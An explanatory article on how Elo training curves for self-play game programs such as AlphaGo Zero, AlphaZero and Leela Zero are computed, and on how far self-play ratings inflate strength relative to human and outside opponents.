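# Self-play Elo curves and what they say about strength relative to humans

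## Elo ratings, self-play training and the claims in question

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against themselves, without using human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and after 36 hours of training outperformed AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after 4 hours of training.

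Both times are read from a graph of Elo rating against training time, at the point where the program's rating passes that of the chosen opponent. Such a curve may or may not show that a machine went from knowing only the rules to beating the best humans in an afternoon or a weekend. That depends on what an Elo rating is and whose games were used to calculate it.

### What an Elo rating predicts

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, worked out his system for the United States Chess Federation around 1960. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, describes it as a numerical system in which differences in rating convert into scoring probabilities, and scoring percentages convert back into differences. In the form now most common, a player who stands d points above an opponent has

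expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. An expected score of 0.75 can therefore mean three wins in four games, or an even mix of wins and draws with no losses at all.

| Rating gap (points) | Expected score of the stronger player | Points scored, stronger to weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 55.0% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 3.2 to 1 |
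| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 100 to 1 |
| 1,500 | 99.98% | about 5,600 to 1 |

The formula can also be used to estimate a rating gap from a score. A score of 64% over many games, for example, implies a gap of about 100 points. This works well only when the opponents' ratings are close. Between the last two rows of the table, the weaker player's share drops from one point in a hundred games to one in several thousand, and telling those two apart reliably takes closer to a thousand games than a hundred. The rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, use a slightly different curve (92% at 400 points instead of 91%) and round the stronger player's expected score to 1.00 once the gap exceeds 735 points.

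No finite rating gap predicts a score of exactly 100%, so a clean sweep can't be converted into an Elo difference. FIDE treats the difference as indeterminate in that case and enters a notional 800 points. AlphaGo Zero's best-known result is such a sweep, a 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee. That score alone gives a rough lower bound on the gap but no upper bound. Under the Elo formula, a player 600 points stronger would win all 100 games about one time in twenty, and a player 2,000 points stronger would nearly always do so.

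Both DeepMind papers print the Elo formula with the natural exponential, e, where the standard version has 10. Read literally, their formula gives a 200-point favourite an expected score of only 62%. But a caption in the AlphaGo Zero paper gives 75% for the same gap, which fits base 10, so the e is almost certainly a notation error.

### The arbitrary zero, and additivity

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating on a list leaves every prediction the same. FIDE's regulations call the scale "an arbitrary one", and Elo classed it as an interval scale, like Fahrenheit or Celsius. However, Elo points out that the chess scale has no reproducible fixed point comparable to the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale.

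An Elo rating has meaning only within its pool, the set of players whose games against each other produced the ratings. AlphaGo Zero's final published rating of 5,185 is informative only when compared with another rating from the same pool, such as the 4,858 of AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind program. The gap of 327 points predicts a score of about 87% for AlphaGo Zero, which won 89 to 11 in a separate 100-game match with much longer thinking time. Elo works well here, where the gap is small and the two programs played each other.

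To compare a pool's ratings with ratings outside it, someone has to fix at least one of its players, called an anchor, at a value known from elsewhere. Every other player's rating is then calculated from a chain of rating differences leading back to the anchor. The longer the chain, the more the rating depends on an assumption that games between neighbouring players hardly test.

Elo wanted a system that could compare players who had never met, and this requires adding up differences. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, the system puts A 200 points above C and predicts a 76% score, even if A and C have never played. The name for this assumption is additivity. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, write it as

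logit(P_AB) + logit(P_BC) = logit(P_AC)

where P_AB is the probability that A beats B, and the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In terms of the table's last column, the ratios multiply: 1.78 to 1 and again 1.78 to 1 makes 3.16 to 1.

For two steps this is a modest extrapolation, but it becomes much larger over a long series of checkpoints (versions of a network saved at different moments in training). If each of sixteen checkpoints scores 64% against the one before, it gains about 100 points each time, and the last is rated 1,500 points above the first. The ratings then predict that the last checkpoint would lose about one game in 5,600 to the first, although no match between the two has tested this.

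Comparisons between machines and people can rely on the same assumption. A text on the University at Buffalo's website, for instance, uses "additive invariance" to treat a 200-point interval as the same unit from beginner to champion, and places computers four such units above the best human players.

Additivity is a much stronger condition than transitivity, which only requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Bertrand and colleagues give a three-player game that is transitive but not additive. Player 1 beats both of the others by the same narrow margin, while player 2 beats player 3 by a wide one. If the narrow margin is a 55% score and the wide one is 95%, player 1 is clearly the strongest and player 3 the weakest. Yet the best-fitting Elo ratings place player 2 about 77 points above player 1, because player 2's high score against player 3 raises its rating so much. These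 ratings predict that player 2 will score 61% against player 1, but it actually scores 45%.

A rating depends partly on which other players are in the pool. If the pool consists of one program's successive versions, the small rating gains between versions tend to add up to an overestimate of the total improvement. This effect, called self-play inflation, is a bigger concern in chess and Go than rock-paper-scissors cycles, because both games are mostly transitive.

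### How self-play training works

Programs in this family combine a neural network with a tree search. The network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable weights. It takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and a number that estimates who will win. The tree search uses the network to look ahead.

Before each move, the search explores a fixed number of simulated lines. At every step, a line follows the move with the highest score, which is the average evaluation of the positions already explored after that move plus a bonus. The bonus is large for moves that the network rates as probable and the search has seldom visited. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path. Promising moves collect more visits, and the program chooses its move from the visit counts. These counts usually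 point to much better moves than the network's first guess, and the whole method depends on this improvement.

Training turns the difference into a loop:

1. The network starts with random weights, so the first games are nonsense within the rules.
2. The program plays a batch of games against itself, using the search for both sides and some added randomness for variety. AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games per batch, with 1,600 simulated lines for each move.
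3. For every position, the system stores the visit counts and the eventual winner.
4. An optimiser adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the visit counts, and its evaluation closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network goes back into the search, which now plays better games, and the loop repeats.

Step 4 minimises (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖², where z is the result of the game and v is the network's forecast of it. The search produces the move probabilities π, and the network produces the move probabilities p. The last term keeps the network's weights θ from growing too large. No term refers to a human move or a human opponent.

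AlphaGo Zero's system saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps, or about 700 over its three-day run. A checkpoint took over the production of training games only if it scored more than 55% in 400 games against the best version so far. A score of 55% corresponds to the 35-point Elo gap in the first row of the table. AlphaZero had no such test. It continually updated one network and always played with the latest weights.

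In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's account for general readers, Silver and Hassabis (2017) write that each round of self-play training improves performance by a small amount. A rating curve shows the running total of these gains. Because the program plays only itself during training, its developers have to arrange separate matches to measure its strength against other opponents.

Each Elo rating from those matches applies to a network together with its search budget, the thinking time or number of simulated lines it gets per move. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with five seconds per move, but the same network was rated only 3,055 without any search, when it played the move to which it gave the highest probability.

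### The programs

These are the programs that matter for the argument, in rough order of appearance:

- AlphaGo Fan learned from human expert games first and self-play second, and beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015.
- AlphaGo Lee, a larger program on a similar plan, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.
- AlphaGo Master used the network design and training algorithm of AlphaGo Zero but started from human games; it won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals in January 2017.
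- AlphaGo Zero did without human games. DeepMind trained it twice, for three days with a smaller network and for forty days with a larger one; the 36-hour claim comes from the short run, the rating of 5,185 from the long one.
- AlphaZero carried nearly the same algorithm over to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.
- MuZero, from 2019, learned without having the rules of the game programmed into it.
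- Leela Zero is an open-source Go program based on the published description of AlphaGo Zero.
- KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is an open-source Go program that learns from self-play with far less computation.

Unlike these systems, the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero faced relied on evaluation rules that people had written and tuned, and on a very fast search. It served as a baseline, an existing program for AlphaZero to surpass, as Elmo did in shogi and AlphaGo Lee did in Go.

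### Where the best humans stand

For Go, a common reference is goratings.org, where the programmer Rémi Coulom rates professional players from their results. The top players were rated roughly 3,500 to 3,700 in 2016 and 2017. In chess, the best players have had FIDE ratings of around 2,850, and Magnus Carlsen holds the record at 2,882. The two pools share no players and each has its own arbitrary zero, so the higher Go ratings do not show that Go professionals are better at their game than Carlsen is at his.

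DeepMind gave AlphaGo Lee a rating of 3,739. If DeepMind's scale matches the one at goratings.org, that is slightly above the best humans of the time, which is plausible for a program that beat Lee Sedol 4–1. On the same assumption, the final AlphaGo Zero is about 1,500 points above the best humans, and a top professional could expect to win about one game in 5,600 against it. Nobody has played a match that could confirm this estimate, which comes from adding up the rating differences between programs and from the few games those programs played against people.

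## How the published training curves were computed

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues calculated the training curves and the final ratings, including AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, from different sets of games with different thinking times. DeepMind changed this setup for AlphaZero and again for MuZero, but it always used the same program, BayesElo, to estimate Elo ratings from game results. The methods behind the curves therefore differ mainly in who played whom and how long each side could think.

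### AlphaGo Zero's two sets of ratings

In AlphaGo Zero's 400-game promotion tests, both sides searched 1,600 lines per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and always played the move their search had visited most. The training games used the same search but chose the first 30 moves partly at random, so the test games came closer to the program's full strength. At 400 games for each of some 700 checkpoints, the three-day run would have needed about 280,000 test games, compared with 4.9 million training games.

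The training curves were computed from evaluation games between checkpoints, also at 0.4 seconds per move. Silver and colleagues do not say whether these were the promotion tests themselves, though the matching settings suggest they were. If so, each checkpoint played only the best version at the time, and the results form a long chain with few direct games between early and late versions. A 400-game match between players of nearly equal strength has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, or about 17 Elo points. Over a chain of 50 such matches, the random error would grow to roughly 120 points. Games against outside opponents help to limit this error, and DeepMind also played some against baseline programs, whose ratings it fixed at values published in 2016.

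The final ratings come from a separate tournament with five seconds per move. The entrants were the 40-day AlphaGo Zero, its raw network (the network playing without search), the three earlier AlphaGo versions, and the older Go programs Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo. DeepMind fixed AlphaGo Fan, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo at their 2016 ratings and added the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to the data. AlphaGo Lee's rating was not fixed, so its 3,739 comes from the fit.

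| Player | Rating | Lead over the next player in the table | Predicted score against that player |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 | 327 | 87% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1,119 | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 595 | 97% |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 89 | 63% |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 | | |

The programs had equal time but different amounts of computing power. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master each ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. AlphaGo Lee had 48 TPUs, and AlphaGo Fan had 176 graphics processors. The two older programs finished well behind despite having far more hardware.

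### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero had no promotion test, so its training produced no test matches to reuse. Silver and colleagues instead held a tournament between versions from different points in training, at one second per move. They entered one baseline program for each game: Stockfish 8 in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaGo Lee in Go. They fixed each baseline's rating at what they call a publicly available value. For AlphaGo Lee this was presumably 3,739, DeepMind's own estimate from the AlphaGo Zero paper, which they cite for the rating.

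Stockfish is the only outside player, so the height of the whole curve depends on the rating assigned to Stockfish and on its games against AlphaZero. The most informative of these games are against versions of AlphaZero about as strong as Stockfish. An early version that loses every game to Stockfish, or a late one that wins every game, gets its exact rating almost entirely from games against other versions.

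One second was also much more thinking time than AlphaZero had in its self-play training games, where it searched 800 lines per move, which took 40 milliseconds in chess. On the evaluation hardware, it searched about 80,000 positions per second in chess and 40,000 in shogi. The chess curve therefore shows the network's strength with roughly a hundred times as much search per move as it had in training.

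A smaller uncertainty is how varied the evaluation games were. AlphaGo Zero's search randomly rotated or reflected the board before each network evaluation, which helped make repeated games differ. AlphaZero dropped this step because chess and shogi are not symmetric, and it always played the most-visited move in evaluation games. Small timing differences in the parallel search probably made many games differ anyway. But if some games repeated, the ratings are based on fewer independent results than the number of games played.

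In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) plotted MuZero's ratings against training steps and went back to evaluating with the search used in training, at 800 simulations per move. The appendix describes a tournament between versions of MuZero and one baseline, which was Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaZero in Go. The baseline had the equivalent of 100 milliseconds per move. According to the caption to the curves, however, MuZero played AlphaZero in all three games. The two descriptions agree for Go but are hard to reconcile for chess and shogi.

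| Ratings | Search per move | Compared with training | Players from outside the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, training curves | 1,600 lines (0.4 s) | the same | baseline programs at their 2016 ratings |
| AlphaGo Zero, final tournament | 5 s | about 12 times as long | three earlier AlphaGo versions and three older programs |
| AlphaZero, training curves | 1 s | about 100 times as many positions (chess) | Stockfish, Elmo or AlphaGo Lee |
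| MuZero, training curves | 800 lines (about 0.1 s) | the same | Stockfish, Elmo or AlphaZero |

### How BayesElo fits the ratings

BayesElo looks for the set of ratings that best explains all the results at once. Coulom, in *Bayesian Elo Rating*, starts from the standard Elo formula. In a game without draws, the expected score is simply the probability of winning. The probability of the whole record is then

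L = ∏ P(i beats j)^w_ij

where w_ij is the number of games that player i won against player j, and the product runs over all pairs. The program starts from a guess and adjusts the ratings in rounds until the probability stops rising.

An expected score of 0.5 could mean a certain draw or an equal chance of winning and losing, so BayesElo adds a parameter for how common draws are. It adds another for the advantage of moving first, which Coulom puts at about 33 Elo points in chess. He estimated the default values from 29,610 games in a series of computer chess tournaments.

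The best-fitting ratings have a simple property in the version without draws. If we set the derivative of log L with respect to player i's rating to zero, we get

Σ_j (w_ij − n_ij · P(i beats j)) = 0

where n_ij is the number of games between i and j. Each player's predicted total of wins must equal its actual total. Nothing forces the prediction to be right against any particular opponent. A checkpoint can do better than predicted against its predecessor and worse than predicted against Stockfish, and the fit will still balance.

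BayesElo also treats each opponent separately. An older program, Elostat, replaced all of a player's opponents with a single opponent of average strength. Coulom illustrates the problem with three games: A beats B, B draws with C, and C beats D. Elostat puts B 218 points above C, although their only game was a draw. BayesElo puts C 16 points above B, because C drew with the black pieces. A training run includes players from random movers to the strongest in the world, so averaging opponents would badly distort the ratings.

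### What happens to one-sided results

If one player wins every game, as in a 100–0 result, the best-fitting rating gap is infinite. BayesElo avoids this with a prior, which assumes before any games are played that the players' ratings are probably close together. Large gaps then need many games to support them.

In Coulom's two examples, BayesElo puts the winner 82 points ahead after a single win and 338 points ahead after ten wins out of ten, while Elostat gives 600 points in both cases. Adding 3.3 imaginary draws to the record and applying the plain Elo formula reproduces both BayesElo figures almost exactly. The same approximation gives a gap of about 715 points for a 100–0 score and about 1,110 for a 1,000–0 score.

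The program always returns a finite number, but when one side wins every game, that number depends on how many games they played and how strong the prior is.

The published ratings exclude AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee. The three-day version played that match with two hours of thinking time per side, while the ratings come from the five-second tournament. The tournament has a similar weakness, because no entrant is rated between AlphaGo Lee (3,739) and AlphaGo Master (4,858). With a gap of 1,119 points, AlphaGo Lee should beat AlphaGo Master in about one game in 630. Silver and colleagues do not state how many games the tournament included, so it is unclear whether the gap reflects a few real wins by AlphaGo Lee or mostly the prior. Even a few wins would give only a loose estimate, since one win in 1,000 games instead of two would widen the gap by 120 points.

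The prior pulls ratings together, so it errs toward understating differences in strength and can't be the cause of self-play inflation, which pushes ratings apart.

### The misprinted formula

The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers both print the probability that player a beats player b as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(c · (e(b) − e(a)))), with c = 1/400

where e(a) and e(b) are the two ratings. For a 200-point favourite, the exponential term is exp(−0.5) = 0.61 instead of 10^(−0.5) = 0.32, which is why the predicted score drops from 76% to 62%.

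If DeepMind had used the printed formula, every rating gap would be too wide by a factor of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10). A 76% score would correspond to a gap of 460 points instead of 200, and AlphaGo Zero's lead of 1,446 points over AlphaGo Lee would equal only about 630 on the ordinary scale.

There is strong evidence that the ratings were computed with base 10, not base e. According to both earlier papers, BayesElo produced the ratings, and Coulom gives its formula with base 10. In the MuZero paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the same procedure in nearly the same words, with the same constant, but write 10 in place of e.

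AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master is another check on the base. Base 10 predicts a score within two points of that result, while base e predicts only 69%. The thinking time was longer than in the tournament, but that is unlikely to explain base e's error of 20 percentage points. Both of the earlier papers also leave out the same closing bracket, so the faulty line was probably copied from one to the other, but the curves are on the standard Elo scale.

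### One network, several ratings

The largest Elo gap from thinking time in these papers is 2,130 points, between the 40-day AlphaGo Zero and its raw network, which has the same weights but plays without search. At that gap, the raw network would be expected to win about one game in 210,000 against the full program.

Much of the strength on these curves comes from computation during the game. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network is slightly below AlphaGo Fan and 684 points below AlphaGo Lee, so a training curve for the network alone would still have been below AlphaGo Lee after 40 days. AlphaGo Zero was designed to search, though, so that curve would be an odd way to judge it.

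The choice of search budget can also favour one side. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues tested the finished program at different thinking times and found that AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish or Elmo did. If the chess curve had been computed at a tenth of a second per move instead of one second, AlphaZero would therefore probably have looked weaker relative to Stockfish and passed it later in training.

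How much search helps also depends on the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds, and the finished program played better the longer it searched, up to ten seconds. On Atari games, the gains levelled off at around 100 lines per move. In Go, longer searches helped throughout training, so a different search budget would have moved most of the curve, not just its end.

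The many draws in top-level chess also compress Elo differences, compared with shogi or Go, as Silver and colleagues note. In their 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64%, or a lead of only about 100 Elo points. A chess curve can therefore flatten near the top while the program is still becoming harder to beat.

### More recent curves

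Playing every checkpoint against every other would remove the long chain of neighbours, but it would take a lot of computation. The 700 checkpoints from AlphaGo Zero's three-day run form about 245,000 pairs. At 60 games per pair, that is nearly 15 million games, three times as many as the program played in training.

Rigaux and Kashima (2024), in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation*, used a mixture of pairings that needed fewer games to rate AlphaGateau, a chess program that represents the board as a network of squares and moves. They first had ten saved versions play 60 games against each of the others, 2,700 games in all. They then matched the players so that each met at least five others of similar strength. Most of the games were therefore between closely matched players, where Elo ratings are most informative, while the games among the first ten directly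 linked distant parts of the scale.

Rigaux and Kashima dealt with clean sweeps by adding one imaginary draw to every pairing, so a 60–0 result counts as a gap of about 830 points. When they ran BayesElo on the same games, it ranked the players in much the same order but rated the strong ones higher and the weak ones lower. They attribute this difference to the draws they added. The same games can therefore produce a taller or flatter curve, depending on how the method treats one-sided results.

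AlphaGateau finished at 2,105 points, and a scaled-down AlphaZero with the same amount of training reached 667. These numbers look like ordinary chess ratings only because Rigaux and Kashima set the average of their pool to 1,000. On the chess site Lichess, where AlphaGateau played other programs and some people, its ratings were between 1,829 and 1,991, depending on the time limit. The Lichess ratings are fairly close to the 2,105 from the pool, but this is a coincidence because the pool's average was chosen arbitrarily, so it does not confirm the scale.

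Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) still used BayesElo in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, to compare versions of an AlphaZero-type program on a 9×9 Go board. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and reported the mean, lowest and highest ratings. Their best version averaged 277 points above the standard one. In a separate test, they froze the networks and compared them at several search budgets in both Go and chess, which separates the effect of training from that of thinking time. The two AlphaGo Zero curves each follow a single training run, so they can't show how much a second run with the same settings would have differed.

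## How large the inflation was where it could be measured

Measuring self-play inflation requires results for the same program against both related versions and outside opponents, and only a few projects have both. Their programs usually gained two to five times as much Elo on their self-play scale as against outside opponents, but the ratio varies a great deal between stretches of training.

### AlphaGo Lee's lost 760 points

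After the Seoul match in March 2016, DeepMind presented a chart that rated the winning version of AlphaGo at about 4,500 Elo, with a printed caution that the ratings came from self-play. Lee Sedol's rating was around 3,500, so AlphaGo's apparent lead was about 1,000 points.

A 4–1 result is unlikely with such a lead. With a 1,000-point lead, the weaker player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^2.5), or about 0.3% per game, so his chance of winning at least one game out of five is about 1.6%.

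Go players made similar calculations at the time in a forum thread, *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock you!*. A user called Uberdude calculated that even a rating of 4,000 would have given AlphaGo a 95% chance of winning each game and a 78% chance of winning all five. He concluded that the program didn't look like 4,000, let alone 4,500. The result is only weak evidence against 4,000, since AlphaGo would have had a better than one in five chance of losing at least one game at that rating. Another user thought Lee Sedol should be rated 3,800 or higher. At 3,800, he would have trailed a 4,500-rated AlphaGo by only 700 points, which would raise AlphaGo's chance of losing at least one game to about 8%. Five games can't settle a rating, but they do make a lead of more than 800 points unlikely, because AlphaGo would then lose a game in fewer than one such match in twenty.

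Uberdude also saw a possible defence of the high rating. AlphaGo lost only one game, because of a single move far below its usual standard, so a version without that weakness might really be as strong as 4,500. However, a rating is supposed to predict a player's results, including losses caused by its weaknesses. If AlphaGo's earlier versions seldom exploited the weakness, games against them would hardly lower its rating.

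DeepMind later lowered AlphaGo Lee's rating. In May 2017, the forum user pookpooi, in *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, read it as about 3,700 on a new DeepMind chart. The AlphaGo Zero paper gave it as 3,739 that October. Silver and colleagues explain in the paper that they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

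The revision lowered the program's rating by about 760 points, although the program had not changed. Differences in thinking time or hardware between the two sets of games may explain part of the drop. The new rating fits the result in Seoul much better, since a 239-point lead over a player rated 3,500 predicts a score of 80%.

### Three handicap stones

In Go, a weaker player can receive a handicap of stones placed on the board before the game starts. Among amateurs, one stone makes up for roughly one rank. DeepMind also played handicap games between its own programs, but the results are as hard to apply to humans as the self-play ratings.

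In a May 2017 report from a conference in Wuzhen, Okun relayed figures from David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo. AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to the best earlier programs, such as Zen and Crazy Stone, which played at the level of a 6-dan amateur. AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, and AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Master would therefore be ten stones above a 6-dan amateur if stone handicaps can be added together, which is the same assumption made for Elo differences.

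The handicap stones did not always have the same value. According to pookpooi, AlphaGo Fan gave its four stones but still received the usual 7.5 points for moving second, so the real handicap was closer to three stones. Master gave its three stones without receiving those points.

Silver warned that handicaps between programs do not necessarily convert into handicaps against people. Professional players at the event suggested this was because AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, and so played slack moves when it was ahead. It had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by only half a point the day before. A program that starts three stones ahead may therefore give away points while its estimated chance of winning is still high, which lets a stronger program catch up. A professional with a three-stone lead would probably guard it more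 carefully.

Uberdude raised a similar doubt in 2016, when DeepMind reported that the Seoul version could give AlphaGo Fan three or four stones. He thought programs might handle handicap games badly in general, and suggested that AlphaGo give four stones to Fan Hui instead. That would have been a direct test, but the three games against Ke Jie in 2017 had no handicap.

The published ratings also imply very different Elo values for a stone. AlphaGo Lee is 595 points above AlphaGo Fan, or about 200 points per stone, while AlphaGo Master is 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, or about 370 per stone. pookpooi suggested that each stone is worth more Elo at higher levels, which is plausible. He also noted that the rate for strong amateurs is 230 points per stone on the Go server KGS. At that rate, Master would be rated about 4,400 instead of 4,858.

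### Leela Zero against an opponent that did not change

The best-documented case is Leela Zero, which volunteers trained on their own computers. In 2018 the forum user chut asked, in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, how the program could be rated 12,000 when AlphaGo Master was at only 4,700. Part of the gap exists because Leela Zero's scale sets zero at random play. The rest is inflation, which the project had a useful way to measure.

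In May 2018, Leela Zero's volunteers began testing their networks against ELF OpenGo, an open-source Go program from Facebook. Facebook reports that this version won 20–0 against several of the world's top 30 professionals. ELF's network stayed the same all summer, so any change in its results must have come from Leela Zero or from chance. Uberdude collected the match results in chut's thread. The table adds ELF's lead in Elo points, calculated from its win rate.

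| Date (2018) | Leela Zero version | Leela Zero's listed rating | ELF's win rate | ELF's lead, from the win rate | ELF's listed rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | about #130 | 10,730 | 93% | 449 | 11,198 |
| 5 May | #136 | 10,959 | 94% | 478 | 11,444 |
| 20 May | #141 | 11,185 | 90% | 382 | 11,560 |
| 29 July | #157 | 11,806 | 72.5% | 168 | 11,974 |
| 30 July | #159 | 11,844 | 79.5% | 235 | 12,080 |
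| 16 August | #166 | 12,065 | 74% | 182 | 12,247 |
| 25 August | #172 | 12,236 | 69.7% | 145 | 12,382 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Leela Zero's listed gain is 12,236 − 10,730 = 1,506 points.
2. ELF's lead fell from 400 · log₁₀(0.93/0.07) = 449.4 points to 400 · log₁₀(0.697/0.303) = 144.7 points, so Leela Zero gained about 305 points on ELF.
3. The ratio is 1,506 / 305, or about 4.9.

Leela Zero lost about 70% of its games against ELF. If all 1,506 points had carried over to those games, it would have ended the summer more than 1,000 points ahead of ELF and lost about one game in 440.

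ELF's listed rating rose by 1,184 points over the same period even though its network had not changed, which puzzled people on the forum. The project had no independent rating for ELF. It took ELF's lead in its latest match against Leela Zero and added it to the listed rating of the Leela Zero version in that match. This gave 10,730 + 468 = 11,198 on 4 May and 12,236 + 146 = 12,382 on 25 August. (These leads differ slightly from those in the table, probably because the win rates are rounded.) The sum grew because Leela Zero's listed rating was rising much faster than ELF's lead was shrinking. Taken literally, the August rating means that ELF would score 99.9% against its identical May version. A user named Vargo objected to calling a scale "Elo" if a player could climb 900 points on it without getting any stronger.

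At one point, the scale moved in the wrong direction. In late July the project switched to a larger network, and version #159 was listed 38 points above #157 but did about 67 points worse against ELF.

The ratio of 4.9 is fairly imprecise. If each match had 400 games, like Leela Zero's promotion tests, the gain of 305 points has a margin of error of about 75 points either way, and the ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 6.5. The ratio also describes progress against a single opponent, ELF. From late July, Leela Zero's training data included ELF's games, which may have helped it against ELF in particular. If so, the inflation relative to other opponents would be larger.

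Other followers of the project noticed the mismatch early on. A poster in *LZ's progression* (2018) remarked on a "skyrocket rise" of about 150 self-play points in a few days, just after ELF had beaten version #132 in 93% of games. ELF won 94% of its games against #136, the version at the end of that rise. When Leela Zero's listed rating later reached 15,000, a reply in *How strong is leela zero actually?* guessed that the program was about as strong as AlphaGo Master.

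### Leela Chess Zero against other engines

Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer project that applied AlphaZero's method to chess. In *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)*, AlwaysHasIt, who followed the project, estimated how its networks would score on CCRL, a long-running rating list for chess programs. Each network played at least 150 games against conventional engines of similar strength. AlwaysHasIt hoped to catch changes in strength that the self-play ratings did not show.

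From network 41350 to network 42700, the self-play rating rose 247 points, from 3,028 to 3,275, while the CCRL estimate rose 74 points, from 3,418 to 3,492. The self-play gain was 3.3 times as large. AlwaysHasIt put the error between networks at about 20 points, so the ratio could be between 2.6 and 4.6.

The list has both ratings for 42 networks in this range, including the two endpoints, which could be unrepresentative. A straight line fitted through all 42 rises by about 24 CCRL points for every 100 self-play points, so the self-play rating rises about four times as much as the CCRL estimate. Individual networks vary a lot around the line. For example, networks 41975 and 42000 have nearly the same self-play rating, but their CCRL estimates are 40 points apart.

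Some of this difference may not strictly be inflation. More search can make up for some of a network's weaknesses, so improving the network may add less Elo when both sides search for longer. The engine matches allowed about a minute per game on a home graphics card, and the self-play tests may have used a different search budget.

Leela's measured rating also depends on which engines it plays. Laskos, in *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines*, noticed that Leela often failed to convert winning positions against weaker engines and sometimes blundered against them. Its rating would therefore be lower on a list with many weak engines than on one with only its closest rivals. AlwaysHasIt used the closest rivals, which avoids large rating gaps but leaves out the opponents Leela did worse against than expected.

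Random error also accumulated in the earlier self-play ratings, because Leela Chess Zero had dropped the promotion test and each new network played only the one before it. *Self Elo* (Borrmann, 2018) simulated 100 networks that each improved by exactly one Elo point and played 450 test games. The random error in such a match is about 13 points, and over 100 matches it adds up to about 127, more than the real gain of 100. About one simulated curve in five would show no progress. These errors can lower a rating as easily as raise it, so a high self-play rating in this period could have been due to luck as well as inflation.

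In the same discussion, a user called MathAndreas put Leela Zero's inflation at "approx. factor 3" but didn't show how he got that figure. He proposed testing every new network against a fixed reference network, which would itself be rated by games against conventional engines. This would have replaced the long chain with a single step.

### Minigo and KataGo

There is no inflation figure for Minigo, Google's open-source Go program built to reproduce DeepMind's results, but its developers ran into the same problem. The clearest example in *Results*, their log of training runs, involves ladders, which are long capturing sequences that can run across the board. Minigo's fourteenth training run (v14) produced the first networks that could read ladders reliably. These networks beat those from the twelfth run (v12), but the developers could not tell whether v14 was better at Go in general or was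 just "winning easy rating points" from an opponent that misread ladders. They settled the question by testing against outside opponents, where the best v14 network beat Leela Zero's version #157, which v12 had not done.

The log also includes cases where progress against Minigo's own networks did not carry over to outside programs. The best networks from the tenth run beat those from the ninth convincingly but were still weaker than ELF and Leela Zero. Minigo's developers had tried CGOS, a public server where Go programs play each other, but found it of little help. Some opponents there could exploit the ladder weakness and others could not, so the results split into two groups. Many of the other entrants were versions of Leela Zero with similar styles, which distorted the ratings further. The developers later decided to add outside programs to their own evaluation matches.

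KataGo's developers take more precautions against rating inflation in their public training run, which began in November 2020 and was still going in September 2026, than Leela Zero's did. The ratings come from about 2.1 million games among 958 networks, or roughly 4,500 games per network. According to KataGo's website, the games involve a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but the ratings "might still be mildly inflated" because KataGo plays only other KataGo networks. Nobody has published a measurement of this inflation, so "mildly" is the developers' judgement.

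The website also carries a warning that the games allow each side the same number of simulated lines, not the same amount of time. This favours large, slow networks, since on a given computer each doubling of speed adds around 150 to 250 points. A new, larger network can therefore look much stronger on the graph than it would be on a user's machine, even without inflation.

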